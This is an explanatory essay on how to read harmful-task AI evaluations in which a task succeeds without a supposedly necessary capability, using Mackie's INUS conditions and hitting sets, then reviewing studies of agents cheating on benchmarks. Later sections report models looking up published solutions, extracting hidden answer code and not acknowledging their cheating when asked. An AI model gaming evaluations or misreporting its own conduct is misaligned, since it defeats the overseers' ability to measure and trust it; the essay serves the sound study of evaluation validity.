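# When a harmful task succeeds without the capability thought necessary: noise, irrelevance or another route

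## What a success without the expected capability can mean

In a harmful-task evaluation, researchers give an AI system a harmful job in a simulation, such as committing fraud or breaking into a computer network, and record whether it completes the job. AI developers, government institutes and academic groups run these tests to estimate what damage a system could do and, often, to learn what that damage depends on. Some claim that a system cannot complete a certain harmful task without a certain capability. If a run then succeeds without that capability, the claim may be false, the score may be wrong, or the success may be a fluke. Each explanation leads to a different view of how dangerous the system is.

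### How evaluators score a harmful task

Most of these tests concern agents, which are AI models that work in a loop, use tools such as a web browser or a command line, and decide for themselves what to do next. In *Measuring Harmfulness of Computer-Using Agents* (2025), every task consists of an instruction, a configuration that prepares the simulated computer, and an automatic check of the computer's final state. Each attempt at a task, called a run, takes place in a sandbox, an environment sealed off from real systems. The agent proposes an action, observes the result and adjusts, until it finishes or reaches a limit, by default 15 steps. Because the check covers only the final state, an agent that reaches that state by an unexpected route gets the same score as one that took the expected route.

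Other evaluations grade with more judgement. According to *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026), the AgentHarm test uses language models to grade runs against human-written rubrics, and has 110 base tasks in 11 categories of harm and 104 simulated tools. Evaluators also repeat tasks, because an agent may behave differently each time. In *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems*, Dubois, Zorer and colleagues (2026) ran agents ten times on each of the 40 tasks in Cybench, for a total of 400 runs, each graded pass or fail. Cybench is a set of hacking exercises in which the agent must find a hidden string of text, the "flag".

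A long harmful task requires several capabilities, and a component test measures one of them separately from the whole task. The UK AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* (2026) covers hacking exercises that each isolate a specific skill, as well as a whole task, a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that the institute estimates would take a person 20 hours. Claude Mythos Preview, a model from Anthropic, completed the whole attack in 3 of 10 attempts and got through 22 steps on average.

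To learn what happened in a run, evaluators read its transcript, the full record of the agent's inputs, reasoning text, tool calls and results. The AI Security Institute's *Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations* (2025) analysed 6,390 transcripts from agents built on nine models and tested on 71 hacking exercises. It criticised pass rates for showing how often agents fail but not why. The same problem applies to successes, because a pass rate does not distinguish an agent that broke in through a software flaw from one that came across the password.

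### Necessary conditions and deviant successes

If capability A is necessary for a harmful task, no attempt at the task can succeed without it. Claims that a capability is necessary matter partly because they can support an inability argument, which is the argument that a system is safe because it lacks a capability that serious harm would require.

*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) gives an example of such a claim, in which a coding agent working on a robot company's software could cause unacceptable harm by scheming (covertly working against the people in charge of it) only if it had both stealth at the level of top humans and a basic awareness of its own situation. The paper lists as a possible defeater that an AI without that awareness might still cause harm. According to *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming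 Inability Safety Case* (2026), credible pathways to severe harm that do not need the listed capabilities would weaken the foundation of a similar argument by Google DeepMind.

Only a run that succeeds without A can contradict the claim that A is necessary. A success with A fits the claim, and so does a failure without A. A failure with A also fits, since A may be necessary but not sufficient. Levy (2008), in *Case Studies*, explains this logic for political science and adds that a single contradicting case can be enough, provided that measurement error is low.

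A deviant success is a completed harmful task in which the supposedly necessary capability was absent or unused. In a typical success, the agent had the capability and used it. One possible source of deviant successes is equifinality, where several distinct routes lead to the same outcome. The biologist Hans Driesch introduced the word, Ludwig von Bertalanffy brought it into systems theory, and political scientists now use it too. A condition can be necessary on one route without being necessary for the outcome, which is roughly the idea behind what philosophers call INUS conditions.

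### Lacking a capability and leaving it unused

The phrase "absent or unused" covers two situations that people often confuse, a system that lacks A and an agent that has A but didn't use it in a particular run. If a burglar who can pick locks climbs in through an open window, the burglary shows that lock-picking wasn't necessary at that house on that night. It doesn't show how a burglar without the skill would have done, since the skilled one may have dared to approach the house only because they could pick the lock if they had to.

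It is also harder than it looks to show that a system lacks a capability. A failed component test is the natural place to start, but agents can fail for reasons unrelated to skill. In its transcript study, the AI Security Institute found that one agent refused the task in 10% of its attempts and another set off the provider's policy filter in 30%.

Limits on computing can also affect whether a model succeeds. In the AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved five of the six longest exercises on every attempt under a cap of 2.5 million tokens, the units of text that a model reads and writes. Without the cap, it solved the sixth on every attempt too. Claude Mythos Preview at first failed a simulated attack on industrial equipment, but it got stuck in the part involving ordinary office computers, so the failure was little evidence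 about its skill with industrial systems. A newer version of the model completed the attack in 3 of 10 attempts.

### An invented data set

An invented example makes the problem easier to handle. Nobody ran these tests, and the numbers are purely illustrative. An imaginary team puts agents through 200 runs of a simulated network intrusion, in which the goal is to reach certain data. Coders read the transcripts and note which of four capabilities the agent used in each run:

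- A: writing an exploit, a piece of code that takes advantage of a software flaw
- B: using credentials, such as passwords, found in the environment
- C: persuading a simulated employee
- D: moving through the network to the data

The team claims that every success requires A. The automatic check passed 40 of the 200 runs. On the first coding, the agent used A in 35 of those 40 but not in the other 5.

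The team claimed that successful agents always write exploits, so the five deviant successes are the runs to examine. The other 35 of the 40 successes would be decent support for the weaker claim that successful agents usually write them. The first coding also records only whether an agent wrote an exploit, not whether it could. If a single agent made all 200 runs, the 35 typical successes show that it can write exploits, and the five deviant ones show at most that it sometimes didn't need to. The stronger kind of deviant success requires an agent that fails a good component test for exploit writing and then succeeds at the intrusion.

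### The deviant case in social science

Social scientists have studied such exceptions since at least the 1940s, when Gordon wrote about deviant cases and sociological laws, and Kendall and Wolf about deviant cases in communications research. Lijphart (1971), in *Comparative Politics and the Comparative Method*, cited both and listed the deviant case among six types of case study. In two of these, the atheoretical and the interpretative, the researcher wants to understand the case for its own sake. The other four contribute to theory by generating a hypothesis, confirming one, weakening one (Lijphart's word is "infirm"), or analysing a deviant case.

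Lijphart's distinction between weakening a theory and analysing a deviant case is useful here. A researcher can simply note an exception and treat the theory as slightly weaker. Analysing a deviant case also involves asking why it departs from the generalization, hoping to find a variable nobody had considered or to sharpen a definition. This weakens the original proposition but may produce a stronger modified version, which then needs testing on further cases.

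Lijphart's example of a missed chance was Eckstein's study of Norway, a stable democracy despite deep geographic, economic and cultural divisions that did not overlap. This went against the political scientist David Truman's proposition about overlapping memberships, and Eckstein dropped the proposition. Lijphart objected that Eckstein should have tried to refine it, and that he had refused to compare Norway's divisions with those of other countries. For Lijphart, a deviant case is like an experimental group, with the remaining cases as the control group. By that standard, an evaluator who reads the five deviant runs also needs to compare them with the 35 typical ones.

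Levy's 2008 typology separates the purpose of a case study from the method of choosing the case, which Lijphart's list had mixed. A case study can be used to explain a single case, generate hypotheses, test them, or try out an idea with little effort before a full test. Choosing a deviant case is a method, used mainly to refine hypotheses. It can also contribute to testing, because a closer look may show that the case does not contradict the theory. The researcher may have measured something wrongly, defined a concept badly, missed some context, or applied the theory outside its scope.

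This happened in research on the democratic peace, the claim that democracies do not fight wars against each other. Most investigations of the borderline cases concluded that one side was not a democracy or that the conflict did not qualify as a war. Levy warns that researchers can use such findings, without noticing, to dismiss evidence against a theory they favour. The warning applies directly to an evaluator who has already vouched for a system's safety because it lacks A.

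Lijphart also held that a single case cannot disprove an established generalization, which seems to contradict Levy. I think the gap is smaller than it looks, because Levy uses "falsification" to mean a significant drop in confidence and attaches the condition about measurement error. The invented data haven't been shown to meet that condition, since nobody has yet checked the first coding.

### Six readings of a deviant success

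The first possibility is that the run was not a success. In a December 2025 text on cheating in AI evaluations, NIST, the US standards institute, treats a solution as a measurement problem when it violates the evaluator's intent, regardless of whether the model understood that intent or should have. It identified three cases in which GPT-5 solved a Cybench task by finding the answer or a walkthrough online, and one such case for OpenAI's o3. A check on the flag alone would pass these runs, because the flags were correct. For this reason, Dubois and colleagues suggest reading successful runs that took suspiciously few steps. It is not always clear, though, whether a run should count as a success. A password that the designers accidentally left in the simulation is a flaw in the exercise, but people also leave passwords exposed in real networks.

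The agent may also have used A without the coders noticing. Dubois and colleagues searched their transcripts for refusals using the keywords "dangerous", "not able" and "sorry", but when they read the transcripts, they found that models had also refused in other words. A search for exploit writing could miss cases in the same way. Similarly, a weak component test can miss a capability that the system has.

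A run may also fall outside the scope of the claim. The AI Security Institute notes that its simulated networks have no active defenders and do not penalize agents for setting off alarms. If an agent sets off alarms and still succeeds there, that is not evidence against the claim that an intruder needs stealth to get through a defended network.

A fourth reading is that the agent was lucky, perhaps because it guessed a password or a simulated server happened to fail in a helpful way. A lucky success still refutes the claim that no run succeeds without A, but it is much weaker evidence against the claim that no agent succeeds reliably without A, which is probably what many evaluators mean.

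Alternatively, A may be incidental, meaning that it accompanies successes but doesn't help produce them. Strong agents might write exploits in nearly every run out of habit, but gain access with credentials they pick up along the way. The five deviant runs would then differ from the 35 only in that the agents didn't write exploits.

Finally, the agent may have taken a substitute route, using different capabilities or resources to reach the same outcome. In the invented intrusion, an agent might get in with credentials or by persuading an employee, then move to the data as usual. On this reading, the exploits did provide needed access in the typical successes, but the agent got that access another way in the deviant ones.

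| Reading | How an evaluator tests it | Consequence for danger |
|---|---|---|
| Not a success | Score the run again from the transcript | The pass rate overstates the danger |
| A present but missed | Recode the transcript and improve the component test | Systems that seem to lack A may have it |
| Outside the claim's scope | Compare the set-up of the run with the wording of the claim | The new setting needs its own assessment |
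| Luck | Estimate how many such runs chance and error would produce, and repeat the run | Small per attempt, possibly large over many attempts |
| A incidental | Trace typical successes and see whether they still succeed without A | Lack of A offers no protection |
| Substitute route | Trace the deviant run, then test whether the substitute works again without A | Lack of A protects only where the substitutes are missing too |

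The five runs may have different explanations. One may be a scoring error, another a lucky guess, and the other three evidence of a second route. If the second route is confirmed, the evaluator has to restate the requirement as any one of several capabilities.

The counts alone cannot show which explanation is right. Suppose the imaginary team makes its agents unable to write exploits and repeats the 200 runs. If all five deviant successes were errors and A is necessary, the team should see no real successes. If A was incidental, it should see about 40 again. If there is a substitute route, the number could be almost anywhere between 0 and 40, depending on how many agents that used to write exploits now find the credentials instead.

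## The logic of requirements that can be met in more than one way

If the deviant successes were achieved by a substitute route, exploit writing is neither necessary for the invented intrusion nor irrelevant to it. Philosophers and social scientists have precise terms for such a condition, and the logic behind those terms also determines how much of the team's original claim still holds when there is a second route.

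### Mackie's house fire

In *Causes and Conditions*, Mackie (1965) imagined experts who investigate a house fire and conclude that a short circuit caused it. They know that the short circuit wasn't necessary for a fire, since an overturned oil stove could also have started one. They also know that it wasn't sufficient, since nothing would have caught fire without inflammable material nearby, and a sprinkler in the right place would have prevented the fire.

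According to Mackie, when experts say a short circuit caused a fire, they mean that it belonged to a set of conditions that together were enough for the fire. The set also included the inflammable material and the absence of a sprinkler, which wouldn't have started a fire without the short circuit. The set was unnecessary, because fires can start in other ways. Mackie calls such a factor an INUS condition, after the initials of "insufficient", "necessary", "unnecessary" and "sufficient". The factor is insufficient by itself but necessary to its set, while the set is sufficient to produce the result but unnecessary for it.

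He also gave a formula. Let P be the result, A the factor in question, X the other conditions that A needs, and Y all the other sets of conditions that would be enough for P. Then P occurs if and only if

(A and X) or Y

and neither A nor X is enough for P by itself. In the example, A is the short circuit, X is the inflammable material without a sprinkler, and Y covers the oil stove and everything else that could set the house on fire.

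People who say that A caused P on a particular occasion usually imply that A and X were present and that no alternative in Y was. This is why Mackie's experts trace the actual course of the fire. An evaluator who says that an exploit got an agent into a network would likewise have to check that the agent hadn't also logged in with a password. If two sufficient sets are both present, as when lightning and a burning cigarette end hit the same straw, Mackie accepts that people hesitate to call either one the cause.

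### One capability, two descriptions

Suppose the invented intrusion works as follows. An agent needs a way into the network, which can be an exploit (A), credentials (B) or a persuaded employee (C), and it also needs to move through the network to the data (D). Then the intrusion succeeds if and only if the agent has

(A or B or C) and D

"And" distributes over "or" in the same way that multiplication distributes over addition. Just as (a + b + c) × d equals ad + bd + cd, the condition above is equivalent to

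(A and D) or (B and D) or (C and D)

or "AD or BD or CD" for short. This has the form of Mackie's formula, with D in the place of X and "BD or CD" in the place of Y. A is therefore an INUS condition for the intrusion. It is insufficient without D, but D is insufficient without it, so AD needs both. AD is sufficient, and it is unnecessary because BD or CD would do.

The version with the bracket gives A a different status. Mahoney, Kimball and Koivu (2009), in *The Logic of Historical Explanation in the Social Sciences*, listed five types of cause that historical explanations normally use. A cause can be necessary but not sufficient, sufficient but not necessary, or both necessary and sufficient. The other two types are INUS and SUIN causes. A SUIN cause is a sufficient but unnecessary part of a factor that is itself insufficient but necessary for the outcome.

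For example, a bank might ask new customers for proof of identity and a deposit. A passport is sufficient to prove identity but not necessary, because a driving licence would also do. Proof of identity is necessary for opening the account but not sufficient, because the bank also requires the deposit. The passport is therefore a SUIN condition for opening the account. Similarly, A is sufficient but unnecessary for having a way into the network, and a way in is necessary but insufficient for the intrusion.

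The table below covers every combination, with B and C merged into one column to keep it short.

| Row | A | B or C | D | (A or B or C) and D | AD or BD or CD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| 2 | yes | yes | no | no | no |
| 3 | yes | no | yes | yes | yes |
| 4 | yes | no | no | no | no |
| 5 | no | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| 6 | no | yes | no | no | no |
| 7 | no | no | yes | no | no |
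| 8 | no | no | no | no | no |

The last two columns are identical, so the two formulas are equivalent. A isn't necessary, since the agent succeeds without it in row 5, and it isn't sufficient, since the agent fails with it in row 4. A can still matter. In rows 3 and 7 the agent has D but lacks B and C, and it succeeds only in row 3, where it has A.

D is present in every successful row, so it is necessary. It is still an INUS condition under Mackie's definition, because he allowed an INUS condition to be part of every sufficient set. His example is the yellow fever virus. Nobody gets yellow fever without it, but it doesn't make an immune person ill. In the list by Mahoney and colleagues, D fits better under causes that are necessary but not sufficient.

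A is an INUS condition because it works only in combination with D, and a SUIN condition because B or C could replace it. An evaluator who wants to know what would happen without A has to look at these substitutes. An agent that succeeded would certainly have failed without D, but it would have failed without A only if it couldn't have used B or C instead. Mahoney and Barrenechea, in *The logic of counterfactual analysis in case-study explanation*, compared four kinds of what-if claim and concluded that those about necessary and SUIN conditions are more useful than those about sufficient and INUS conditions.

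### From routes to requirements

"AD or BD or CD" lists routes, any one of which is sufficient. "(A or B or C) and D" lists requirements, all of which are necessary. Logicians call the first disjunctive normal form and the second conjunctive normal form.

Evaluators usually discover routes, since the transcript of a successful run shows one combination of capabilities that worked. But an inability argument depends on requirements. Evaluators can derive these from routes, because success requires at least one capability from a given set if and only if the set shares a member with every route.

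If a set of capabilities shares a member with every route, any agent that succeeds must have had a capability from the set, because it completed one of those routes. If the set misses a route entirely, an agent with only the capabilities on that route would succeed with nothing from the set, so the set can't be a requirement.

Mathematicians call a set that contains at least one member of every route a hitting set. A hitting set is minimal if removing any one of its members would make it miss a route. A requirement based on a set that isn't minimal is true but weaker than it could be. For example, if the routes are AD, BD and CD, then every success involves A or D, but A is unnecessary in that requirement because every success involves D.

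For these routes, D is one minimal requirement. A set without D must contain A to touch AD, B to touch BD and C to touch CD, so the only other minimal requirement is "A or B or C". These are the two requirements in the original formula. Both sets are minimal even though one has a single member and the other has three, so a minimal set need not be the one with the fewest members.

An agent that meets every minimal requirement must also have a complete route. If it had none, it would lack at least one capability on each route. The missing capabilities would form a hitting set, which would contain a minimal hitting set. The agent would have none of the capabilities in that minimal set, so it would fail a minimal requirement, contradicting the assumption that it meets them all.

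Any INUS condition in a list like this is also either necessary or SUIN, so A's double status isn't peculiar to the example. Suppose a capability is on a route of two or more capabilities, none of them superfluous. A set made up of that capability and every capability *not* on its route includes at least one member of each other route, because no other route lies wholly inside this one. We can then remove members until no more can go without leaving some route unrepresented. The original capability has to stay, because nothing else in the set is on its route. If it ends up alone, it is necessary. Otherwise it is one of several alternatives that meet a requirement, which makes it a SUIN condition.

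All of this assumes that the list of routes is complete and that having an extra capability never hinders success. The second assumption could be false. For instance, an agent that better understands what a task is for might refuse a harmful one that a weaker agent would complete.

### What one new route does to the requirements

Suppose one of the imaginary team's agents gets the data without entering the network, by finding a backup copy on an outside server (E) and breaking the encryption (F). The routes are now AD, BD, CD and EF.

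To touch EF, a set needs E or F. To touch the other three routes, it needs either D or all of A, B and C. Combining these gives four minimal requirements:

- D or E
- D or F
- A or B or C or E
- A or B or C or F

The distributive law gives the same result, because "or" distributes over "and" too. "D or (E and F)" is equivalent to "(D or E) and (D or F)", and the same step works for "A or B or C".

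A single real success along EF shows that D isn't necessary either, though nobody on the team had doubted that it was, since the whole argument was about exploits. After that success, no single capability is necessary. A capability that was necessary on its own stays necessary only if the new route includes it. If the agent had entered on a stolen laptop that was already logged in (G) and then moved through the network as usual, D would have remained necessary.

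| Routes to the data | Minimal requirements |
|---|---|
| AD, BD, CD | D; "A or B or C" |
| AD, BD, CD, GD | D; "A or B or C or G" |
| AD, BD, CD, EF | "D or E"; "D or F"; "A or B or C or E"; "A or B or C or F" |

Coders who check a deviant run only for A would miss this, count the EF run as evidence about exploits, and go on believing that D is necessary. So every capability on the list is worth recording for each deviant run, including those that seem beyond question.

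Routes are much more likely than requirements to stay valid when evaluators learn something new. The discovery of EF changed both of the old requirements, but AD, BD and CD all still work. A new route makes an old one obsolete only if the new route is a shorter version of the old one. This would happen if D turned out to be enough without a separate way in.

Mackie's account explains why. People know that eating sweets causes tooth decay, although they can't list everything else that has to be in place or every other way in which teeth decay. They can know that A is an INUS condition if they know that *some* X and *some* Y fit the formula, but to know that "A or B or C" is a requirement, they have to know that Y contains no alternatives besides B and C.

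The difference is easy to miss in everyday language. Mackie points out in a footnote that people say "nothing but X will do" when they mean that X is necessary. Taken literally, the phrase means only that there is no other sufficient condition. X is then necessary only if we also assume that the result never occurs without a sufficient condition. An evaluator could trace a hundred intrusions that began with an exploit and be quite sure about AD, but those runs wouldn't show that the list of routes was complete.

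The list of requirements can also become very long. If the routes share no capabilities, each minimal requirement contains exactly one capability from each route, so the number of requirements is the product of the routes' lengths. Three routes of two capabilities each give 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 requirements. Ten routes of three capabilities each give 59,049 requirements, each with ten alternatives. People dispute whether such long disjunctions are still informative.

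Any list of this kind holds only for a certain setting, which Mackie calls a causal field. In his example, the virus can help explain why some human beings get influenza and others don't, but it can't explain why only some people get influenza *when the virus is present*, because it is there in every case.

For an evaluator, the simulated network is part of the field. Credentials exposed in every run, for example, help make B a way in. In a network without exposed passwords, employees to persuade or an outside backup, AD might be the only route left. The team's claim that every success requires A would then be correct for that network, but still wrong for the one the team tested.

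### Regularity theories and superfluous conditions

Mackie's analysis is a regularity theory of causation: it explains causation through patterns in what happens, without appealing to hidden causal powers. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Regularity and Inferential Theories of Causation* (2021), the most influential such theory is David Hume's, which John Stuart Mill and then Mackie refined. The approach lost ground after the philosopher David Lewis criticised it in 1973 and proposed analysing causation through counterfactuals instead.

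Some methods of data analysis still rest on regularity theories. Baumgartner and Falk's *Boolean Difference-Making* develops a modern version as a foundation for two of them. One is qualitative comparative analysis (QCA), which researchers have used in hundreds of studies, mainly in the social sciences. The other is coincidence analysis (CNA), which also handles several effects at once. Both search a table of cases, such as runs coded for A, B, C and D, for combinations of conditions that are sufficient or necessary for an outcome, and in effect produce a list of routes to it.

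On the modern theory, the causes of an effect belong to a minimally necessary disjunction of minimally sufficient conditions. A combination of conditions is minimally sufficient if it is sufficient but removing any one condition would make it insufficient. Similarly, a disjunction is minimally necessary if it is necessary but removing any one alternative would make it unnecessary. Mackie already required minimal sufficiency, and Graßhoff and May added minimal necessity in 2001.

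The sufficiency clause removes unneeded conditions from a combination. Suppose some of the imaginary team's agents keep notes while they work (N). The combination ADN is sufficient for the intrusion, but so is AD, so the clause removes N.

The necessity clause deals with a problem that Mackie noticed. Factory hooters in Manchester sound at five o'clock, and shortly afterwards workers in London go home. The hooters don't cause the Londoners to leave, but together with suitable background conditions they form a sufficient condition for their leaving, so they count as a cause under Mackie's original theory. He tried to solve the problem with a notion of causal priority, but did not think his analysis of it succeeded.

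Baumgartner and Falk illustrate the necessity clause with a city that has two power stations. The city has power if the wind farm is running and there is wind, or if the nuclear plant is running. An alarm sounds whenever either station is down. If the alarm is silent, the city has power, so the silence is a minimally sufficient condition for power, but it doesn't cause it. The necessity clause excludes the silence as a cause because the nuclear plant is running whenever the alarm is silent, and the two real causes already cover every case in which the city has power.

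An evaluator could make the same mistake with a test result. Suppose the team also records whether an agent passed an advanced exam (T). Only agents with both A and D pass it, though not all of them do. Every agent that passes can complete the intrusion, so T looks like a fourth route. If the team left T on the list, the rule for requirements would turn D into "D or T", as if passing an exam could replace the ability to move through a network. The necessity clause removes T because AD already covers every agent that passed, and D becomes a requirement again.

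Baumgartner and Falk also prove that a correct list is free of superfluous parts exactly when every factor in it has a "difference-making pair". This is a pair of cases in which the factor's partners are present and no alternative route is complete. The factor and the effect are both present in one case and both absent in the other. Rows 3 and 7 of the truth table are such a pair for A.

To find this pair, the team needs to look beyond its 40 successes to at least one of the 160 failures, specifically an agent that could have moved through the network but had no way in. Identifying such an agent would require a component test for D, because the transcript coding records only what agents used, and an agent that never entered the network had no chance to move through it.

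A formula can have causation backwards even after its superfluous parts have been removed. In the city, for example, the nuclear plant is running if and only if either the city has power while the wind farm is down or the alarm is silent. Baumgartner and Falk reject this formula because it follows logically from the formulas for the power supply and the alarm, and so adds nothing to them. About 35% of the causal structures they generated at random produced backward formulas of this kind.

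Their last safeguard is that a factor counts as a cause only if it stays in the formula when researchers add further factors. If nobody had recorded whether there was wind, the backward formula would have survived, because the correct formula for the power supply would not have been available to replace it. A capability could likewise appear on a route only because the team hadn't yet coded the capability that makes the route succeed. On this theory, a conclusion from incomplete data is provisional, and it gains support with each added factor it survives.

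### Objections to the modern theory

De Souter (2025), in *A reductive INUS theory of causation*, counts equifinality among the central principles of these theories. In these theories, equifinality also helps to distinguish causes from effects. If AD were the only route, AD and success would each imply the other. With several routes, AD still implies success, but success alone doesn't show which route the agent took.

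The philosopher Jaegwon Kim raised an older objection in 1971, that some data fit several formulas equally well. In an example that De Souter discusses, an effect occurs when K and L are both present and when both are absent. A third alternative is needed to fit the data, but it could be either "M without K" or "L with M", and no case distinguishes the two. Baumgartner and Falk reply that the example contains too few factors. They assume that the actual world has one definite causal structure and that adding factors will eventually reveal it. De Souter accepts this as an answer to Kim.

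The ambiguity depends on alternatives that involve the absence of something, such as M without K. It can't arise for capabilities if having an extra capability never causes failure and every combination occurs in the data. An agent with exactly the capabilities on one minimal route can succeed only by that route, so every correct list must include that route.

De Souter's own objection is harder to answer by adding factors. In her example, one factor helps to produce a second, and the two together produce a third. A rival formula fits the same data, but in that formula the second factor contributes to the third only when one of the second factor's causes is absent. She gave each alternative in the example its own factor that can switch it on or off, to rule out the explanation that the ambiguity arises because the example is too simple.

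De Souter proposes to repair the theory with a condition from Zhang and Zhang's *A New Minimality Condition for Boolean Accounts of Causal Regularities*. The condition rules out a formula if a smaller set of its factors would already determine whether the effect occurs. It therefore rules out the rival formula, which uses five factors when four of them are enough. The condition amounts to comparing cases in which all the other factors stay the same. One can object that this ignores the principle that causes act in combination, but De Souter answers that the condition only requires that no sufficient combination of the other factors is present in either case. She reports that simulations have found no structure of the relevant complexity that the repaired theory fails to identify, but there is no general proof yet.

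Others have made similar criticisms. Zhang (2017), in *On the Minimization Principle in the Boolean Approach to Causal Discovery*, presented apparent counterexamples to the way CNA removes superfluous conditions. *Causal Minimality in the Boolean Approach to Causal Inference* argues that the approach should either give up its minimality condition or adopt a stronger one. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Andreas and Günther (2024) argue that Baumgartner's regularity theory can define causation in non-causal terms or handle the standard examples, but not both. They think an earlier theory of their own has the same problem.

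Most of this dispute is about whether regularities alone can define causation. Evaluators don't have to rely on regularities alone, because they can remove an agent's credentials and rerun the task. The theory's restriction to deterministic causes matters more to them. Every formula above treats a complete route as a guarantee of success, but Claude Mythos Preview completed the same simulated attack on some attempts and failed on others. Baumgartner and Falk acknowledge that real data usually only approximate strict patterns, which is why QCA and CNA use measures of fit.

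An agent that has everything on a route may still fail by chance. This shows that the route is unreliable, but it doesn't contradict any requirement. A chance success casts doubt on a requirement if the agent hadn't completed any of the known routes.

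## Checking that the success was real and the capability was missing

The formulas for routes and requirements treat every "yes" and "no" in the data as correct, so they are sensitive to mistakes. Because one success along EF was enough to show that D wasn't necessary, a false one would have misled the team. An evaluator therefore has to establish that the agent did the harm and did it without the capability. Checking the harm first saves work, because if the agent didn't do it, there is no need to check which capabilities were missing.

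### Whether the harm occurred

An automatic check can pass work that is wrong or incomplete. Luo, Luu and colleagues (2026), in *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents*, examined 3,810 runs that had passed tasks from five sets of agent tests. They call a pass "unearned" if it doesn't reflect the capability the task is meant to measure. Some unearned passes involved no clear trickery. One agent put its tests in a new file, although the task required an existing one. Another retrieved only the opening words of a web page, then made confident claims about the rest.

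In a harmful task, the equivalent would be an agent that fills in a fraudulent payment form but never submits it, and passes because the check requires only a completed form. To avoid this, evaluators can decide in advance which change in the simulated world counts as the harm, and check for it. They can also include a version of the task that nobody can complete, since any pass on it must be false. Luo and colleagues mention an earlier test, ImpossibleBench, that does this with programming tasks whose instructions and tests contradict each other.

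### Answers read and scorers exploited

Agents also cheat often. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis, Dawson and colleagues (2026) gave 22 models 23 medium-difficulty hacking exercises from Cybench, with web access and up to 30 minutes or 1,000 steps per run. Every model attempted each exercise three times: once with no instruction about cheating, once with an instruction to solve the exercise legitimately, and once with a threat of automatic failure for cheating.

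This produced 1,518 transcripts. A language model read each one for signs of cheating. Because it tended to overlook cheating deep inside long transcripts, a program also searched for suspicious commands and web queries. The language model then reconsidered the cases where the two disagreed, and a human reviewer settled the rest.

When the models were given no instruction about cheating, they passed 41.5% of the exercises on average, but only 26.1% without any sign of cheating. They cheated in 78 of the 210 passes, mostly by looking up published solutions, and 21 of the 22 models cheated at least once. GPT-5.4 passed ten exercises, but only two without signs of cheating.

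The difference between 41.5% and 26.1% probably overstates how many passes depended on cheating, because Kouremetis and colleagues label a pass as cheated if the transcript contains any attempt to cheat. A pass would get this label even if the agent searched for a solution, found nothing and then solved the exercise by itself.

A cheated pass also doesn't show that the agent lacked the skill. When Claude Opus 4.8 wasn't told to solve the exercises legitimately, it passed 19, 11 of them with signs of cheating. When it was told to, it passed 20, all cleanly. Each model attempted each exercise only once per instruction, and the authors estimate that two sets of runs can differ by about four exercises by chance. The rise from 8 clean passes to 20 is much larger, so the model could evidently have solved many of the exercises on which it cheated.

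Luo and colleagues use a stricter definition, which requires evidence showing how the agent cheated, that it chose to cheat, and that the cheating affected the grade or was meant to. On SWE-Bench Pro, a set of programming tasks, they found violations on 24% of the compared tasks for Anthropic's Opus 4.7, 73% for its later Fable 5, 11% for the newer Fable 5.1 and 0% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The set-ups may partly explain these differences, because some gave agents more access than others to the internet or to a project's version history, which often contained the correct solution.

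A rate of zero on one kind of task is weak evidence about other kinds. *CHEATBENCH* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gave agents opportunities to cheat in ten categories of task. For example, an agent that had to work out where a photograph was taken could find a file with the coordinates. Overall cheating scores for nine agents ranged from 11.2% to 77.9%. GPT-6 Astra never sought the existing fix in the programming tasks, which agrees with the result on SWE-Bench Pro, but it tried to cheat in 90% of its mathematical research runs. Phan and colleagues warn that a low score shows only that an agent didn't take the opportunities they had planted.

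The AI Security Institute's (AISI's) *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model tried to cheat some of the time in AISI's own hacking tests. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* counts five models and gives a rate of 14.1% for GPT-5.4. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Every Frontier Model Cheated* (2026) reports 475 runs per model. AISI reviews transcripts by hand before publishing capability results, and to its knowledge no successful cheating has inflated them.

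Evaluators can't rely on agents to report their own cheating. When AISI asked models about their cheating, they didn't consistently acknowledge what they had done, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. Their reasoning text often didn't mention it either. Evaluators therefore have to read the transcript to check what the agent did.

### Three estimates for one model

METR, which tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, ran into this problem in June 2026 with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. It wanted to estimate the model's 50% time horizon, the length of task that the model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a person. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, METR used more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day.

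METR (2026) detected a higher rate of cheating than for any public model it had tested with the same agent set-up. In one task, for example, the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. The estimate depended heavily on what METR did with such runs:

| Treatment of cheating runs | Estimated 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
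| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR considers none of these estimates robust. If the results are meant to show what the model could do without cheating, counting cheating runs as failures assumes that it would have failed without the shortcut, and counting them as successes assumes that it would have succeeded. Leaving them out avoids both assumptions, but it left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that mattered most. METR concluded that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art, but it based this on the long-term trend and other test scores that OpenAI had supplied.

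Removing the shortcut and repeating the task is better where possible. Luo and colleagues did this in three case studies. In one, three models had downloaded the answer to a task about reconstructing a robot. After the researchers blocked outside network access, one of nine new attempts succeeded, and it did so legitimately.

In another case, an early repair blocked the agent's original path to the protected material but left a readable copy elsewhere, and the agent found it in one of seven new attempts. An agent may find another shortcut when one is blocked, so it isn't enough to confirm that the old one no longer works. Kouremetis and colleagues saw a similar shift when they threatened agents with failure. The number of runs with forbidden web searches fell from 161 to 25, but the number in which agents searched the test's own files and systems rose from 15 to 20.

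### Whether the shortcut would exist outside the test

Cheating can invalidate a capability score, but the shortcut may still be a real route to harm. AISI counts an action as cheating if it takes a shortcut that is outside the task's scope or against its rules. For instance, a hacking exercise might forbid agents from attacking a neighbouring computer, a rule that criminals don't have to follow.

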